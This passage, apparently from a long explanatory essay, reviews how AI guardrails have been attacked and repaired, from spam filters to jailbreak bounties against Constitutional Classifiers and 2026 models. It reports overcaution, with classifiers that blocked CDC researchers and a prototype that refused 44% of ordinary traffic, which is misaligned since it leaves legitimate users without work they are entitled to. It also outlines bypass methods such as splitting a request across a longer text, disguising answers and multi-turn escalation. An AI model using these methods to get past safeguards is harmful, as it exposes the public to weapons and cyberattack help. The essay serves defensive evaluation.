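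Finding an attack can also take many more attempts than copying one. At the highest reasoning level, people needed 22.6 attempts to find a successful prompt, but 19% of the prompts found at other levels worked there. If those chances were independent, someone with a list of such prompts would need about five tries. A defence that doubles the effort of finding an attack does little against people who share their prompts, unless the developer blocks those prompts quickly.

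Most importantly, a measured cost is only the cost of the cheapest attack tried so far. It can fall suddenly, as it did for GPT-OSS-Safeguard, so a high cost can create the same overconfidence as a low attack success rate. Cost works well for comparing two defences against the same attackers with the same tools, but a claim about future attackers needs to state when the cost was measured and which attack was used.

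## What happened to deployed systems

Email providers were using text classifiers against spammers years before anyone attacked a neural network with synonyms. Spammers misspelled telltale words or padded their advertisements with words from ordinary mail. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described the contest as a game. Every change to a message has some drawback for the spammer, who looks for the changes with the smallest drawbacks that still get it delivered. The filter predicts those changes and checks whether an innocent-looking message could be altered spam. This filter made fewer mistakes on altered messages than an ordinary one, but the spammer could then adapt to it.

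Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words a spammer had to add to blocked messages to get them past a filter. With two common kinds of filter, adding 150 words or fewer got half the blocked spam through, even if the spammer couldn't test messages on the filter first. A spammer who could test them needed only about 30 words.

Operators responded by retraining their filters on new spam, some of it reported by users. They also used evidence that a spammer can't change by editing the text, such as the sending server's record.

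An imperfect filter was still useful because spammers depend on volume. Suppose a spammer sends a million messages and makes one sale for every 100,000 delivered, which gives ten sales without a filter. A filter that blocks 98% of the messages cuts this to an average of 0.2. If the spammer then gets half the blocked messages through by padding them, the average rises to about five, still only half the original sales, and falls again once the operator retrains the filter. Users can delete the messages the filter misses.

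Google's Perspective, which scores comments for toxicity, had similar weaknesses. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) lowered its scores for insults by misspelling them or putting punctuation inside them. Perspective also gave high scores to some harmless sentences that denied an insult. They suggested training on altered comments, correcting the spelling before scoring, and temporarily blocking users who seemed to be testing the system. Two years later, Gil and colleagues still lowered many scores with character changes they had developed on their own classifier. But a website can use the scores to decide which comments a moderator reads first, and readers can report insults that the system misses.

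### Did new versions fix old weaknesses?

Companies often replace their chat models, which gives them many chances to fix known weaknesses. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) compared successive versions of commercial and open models, and a later extension of the study added newer ones. The researchers used TextBugger, BERT-Attack and other old methods to alter the text in classification tasks, and ran three automated jailbreak methods, including PAIR.

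Newer versions sometimes resisted jailbreaks less well than older ones. Of three versions of GPT-3.5, the one from November 2023 refused jailbreaks most often, and its January 2024 successor refused fewer. GPT-4's January 2024 version resisted all three jailbreak methods best, while its April version did worst against one of them. GPT-4o improved more steadily, and its last version generally resisted jailbreaks best.

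The GPT-3.5 version that resisted jailbreaks best was the worst at classification. When Liu and colleagues altered the instructions for judging film reviews, its accuracy was 3.8%, compared with 55.6% and 43.0% for the other two versions. Even with unaltered instructions, it was only 18.9% accurate because it often didn't answer in the required format. Much of its apparent lack of robustness was therefore a failure to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's new safety measures made the model worse at other tasks, but they couldn't check this without access to the model.

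PAIR and similar methods adapt their prompts to each target, so the jailbreak results show only that the methods kept working. An old prompt that worked unchanged on a new model would be stronger evidence of neglect.

### Constitutional Classifiers under attack

Anthropic's guardrails have one of the longest public records of attack and repair. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version, which was designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its developers start with a "constitution", a written list of permitted topics, such as school chemistry, and restricted ones, such as how to obtain restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes prompts and answers on each topic. Programs then translate and paraphrase these and combine them with known jailbreaks.

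The developers use the resulting texts to train two classifiers. One screens the user's prompt. After each token the chat model writes, the other estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it can stop the answer before it is finished. If a new danger appears, they can add it to the list and generate new training data.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all ten test questions. About 183 of them actively participated, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. Nine reports reached that level of detail on more than six questions.

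In many of the best reports, participants exploited the scoring. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. One report seemed to be a complete success because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

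The prototype was also unusable as a product, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to computing costs. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%. The thousands of hours of human attack were against the prototype, so they are weak evidence of how well the later version would have resisted human attackers.

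Anthropic later opened a version to public attack. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, only one attempt fully succeeded in more than 3,700 hours of human attack. AISI then defeated the system with an automated method whose only feedback was whether an input had been blocked. The same method beat the input classifier that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The hours of human testing were therefore a poor predictor of how well the system would resist an automated attack.

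Cunningham and colleagues describe two further weaknesses that Anthropic's own testers found. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a longer text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the prompt. Both methods made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one such attack and to 49% with another. This difference suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

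The developers responded with the exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. To save money, they then had a small classifier check everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the final version, the first check is a "probe", a simple formula applied to numbers the chat model already computes, so it adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

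The table compares the four systems. A serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The cost column shows how much extra computing each system needs relative to the first system's extra computing.

| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per 100,000 attempts | Relative cost | Traffic refused |
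|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is well established, but the fall in the failure rate is less certain. If the final system had failed at the same rate as the third, there would still have been a 48% chance of at most one failure in 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, the chance would have been about 12%. The systems also protected different models, and the developers changed the questions and rewards between tests.

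People spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the single serious failure took 30 hours to find. No attack got answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. The third system had passed that test too, but experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for it. A bounty programme can therefore miss attacks that other people find.

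### Safeguards in 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The earlier system refused far less, 0.05% of traffic, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many requests. Because a weaker answer is less frustrating than a refusal, the company could set a stricter threshold.

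An external bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours. Another tester sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short period before launch.

The best-defended models now take much longer to break. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports that the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from minutes to several hours. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the gain is limited to certain models and subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, a tester says that the newest models from some companies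 take about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while those from others take about five hours.

FAR.AI found an even wider range in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a program that combines parts of known jailbreaks and sends the results to four models, using several hundred thousand prompts in total. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one subject. The table shows the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

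| Model | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyberattacks; $58 for an attack that worked in every subject |

These prices are for an attacker with little skill who uses FAR.AI's program. For some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. FAR.AI also withheld some attacks, so $14,000 is a lower limit for one search method, and another method might cost less.

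Open models can be even weaker. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May for *Security Stress Test*. The model refused every direct harmful request, but three attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every subject. One was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes of effort. The other two took 45 and 150 minutes to develop. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming, so the jailbreak tax was close to zero.

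This is the clearest case of an old weakness remaining after an update. The model would have scored perfectly on a test of only direct requests.

Cisco's results from July look worse for the leading companies. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by moving gradually towards the forbidden subject. The highest success rate was 88%, and no model resisted completely. This is compatible with FAR.AI's finding that Fable 5 held up, because a conversation can yield some forbidden information without giving the user a method that works on most requests. The success rate also doesn't measure how harmful the answers were.

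Strict safeguards also harm legitimate users. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Anthropic had chosen to route most biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5 over to Opus 4.8 until it could make the classifiers more precise. For a scientist working on an outbreak, a false alarm may be much more harmful than a genuine email landing in the spam folder.

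### Watching accounts and repairing holes

Most experiments on text classifiers tested each input on its own. A company that runs a chat service can also look for patterns across many requests. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over several requests. The company thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can notice them before anyone uses them widely.

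This makes attacks that need many attempts harder to carry out. An attacker who needs thousands of tries will usually trigger the classifiers many times, and the company can suspend the account, as OpenAI did with Limbach and colleagues' account. Attackers can open more accounts or copy a prompt that already works, but opening accounts takes time, and the company can look for a known prompt. Storing the traffic also reduces privacy, especially for business customers who would prefer that nobody stored their data.

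Monitoring is useful only if repairs follow quickly. Three days after Fable 5 became available, the US government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed its safeguards and got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration.

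Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. The new classifier also flagged more harmless programming requests. Developers faced the same trade-off when they retrained the offensive-language filter and the Russian guardrail. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't predict how well the classifier will handle new ones.

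Anthropic and several other companies proposed a severity scale in response to the dispute over how serious the bypass was. Anthropic would score a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. The scale could distinguish the Amazon finding from a method that unlocks every dangerous ability, but the developer has to know what other models can do, which changes every month.

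Companies now also search for jailbreaks automatically. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It says it also reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes the weaknesses and tests again.

Outsiders can't always confirm such repairs. After AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. According to The Decoder, a configuration problem then prevented AISI from checking how effective the final version was.

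None of this helps much once a developer has released a model's weights. Anyone with a copy can run it without guardrails or monitoring, and the developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded. Struppek and colleagues point out that a jailbreak for such a model may keep working indefinitely.

### Removing the knowledge

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Refusal training and guardrails are meant to stop a model from revealing dangerous material it has learned. If the model never learned it, a jailbreak can extract less. This is one of the few defences that stay with an open model after release.

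Removing dangerous texts from the training data probably works best when the knowledge is specialised. A model that is good at programming may be able to work out much of what the missing texts about hacking would have taught it. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing selected training data made open protein models worse at dangerous tasks without doing much harm to their performance on other tasks. But the protection didn't necessarily survive fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, so a user with the missing data and some computing power could put the knowledge back. A model may also be able to explain a text that wasn't in its training data if a user includes it in the prompt.

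### Attacks that nobody reports

Most successful attacks on deployed systems stay out of the public record when the attacker wants to keep using the method. A spammer whose message gets through reveals the method to every recipient, and some of them report it, but someone who gets instructions for a weapon from a chat model has no reason to tell anyone. A company that keeps records may find the conversation later, but if its classifiers missed it the first time, the company needs some other reason to look.

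Paid testers report more, but what they report depends on the reward. Anthropic's first programme paid for answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so participants had little reason to improve an attack further once it reached that level. The company also chose its 405 participants from 800 applicants, partly for their experience and ethical judgment. A criminal group or a government would have different skills and could spend far more than $15,000 on a working attack.

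If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, finding none in 1,000 hours is also compatible with a rate of about one every 330 hours. Ten people working eight hours a day would put in 330 hours in just over four days.

Independent testers could fill some of these gaps, but they need access. Anthropic had previously given AISI early versions of its safeguards and information about its classifiers, and AISI's findings led to changes before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the company did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before launch. In late September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. Testers can still examine models after release, but by then any weakness they find is already open to the public.

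Results also go out of date quickly. When Fable 5 returned in July, it had a different classifier from the one it launched with in June, and a company can change a threshold without changing the model's name. An update may block an attack that used to work or allow one that used to fail, as the results for GPT-3.5 suggest. A useful test report therefore gives the date and the safeguards in force as well as the model.

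### When one answer is too many

Spam filters could fail every day and still be worth having, because the harm from each missed message was small and roughly the same. The harm from jailbreaks varies much more. If a guardrail stops 99.9% of attempts to get help with serious crimes, an average of ten in every 10,000 will succeed. That may be acceptable if the answers contain only insults or vague advice, but the average success rate hardly matters if one of them supplies the missing step for a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

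Most weapons, however, take more than one answer to build. Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because a beginner would need reliable help with many steps and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. Their most successful participant got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If someone had an independent 60% chance of getting a good answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Repeated attempts or prior expertise would improve those odds. Cyberattacks can require far fewer steps, since one working exploit for widely used software could do great damage.

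An attacker can also choose which model to ask. If Fable 5 refuses, they can try Grok 4.5 or download an open model and use it without any company monitoring them. Strong safeguards on one model therefore protect the public mainly from misuse of abilities that less protected models lack, and only until one of those models gains them.
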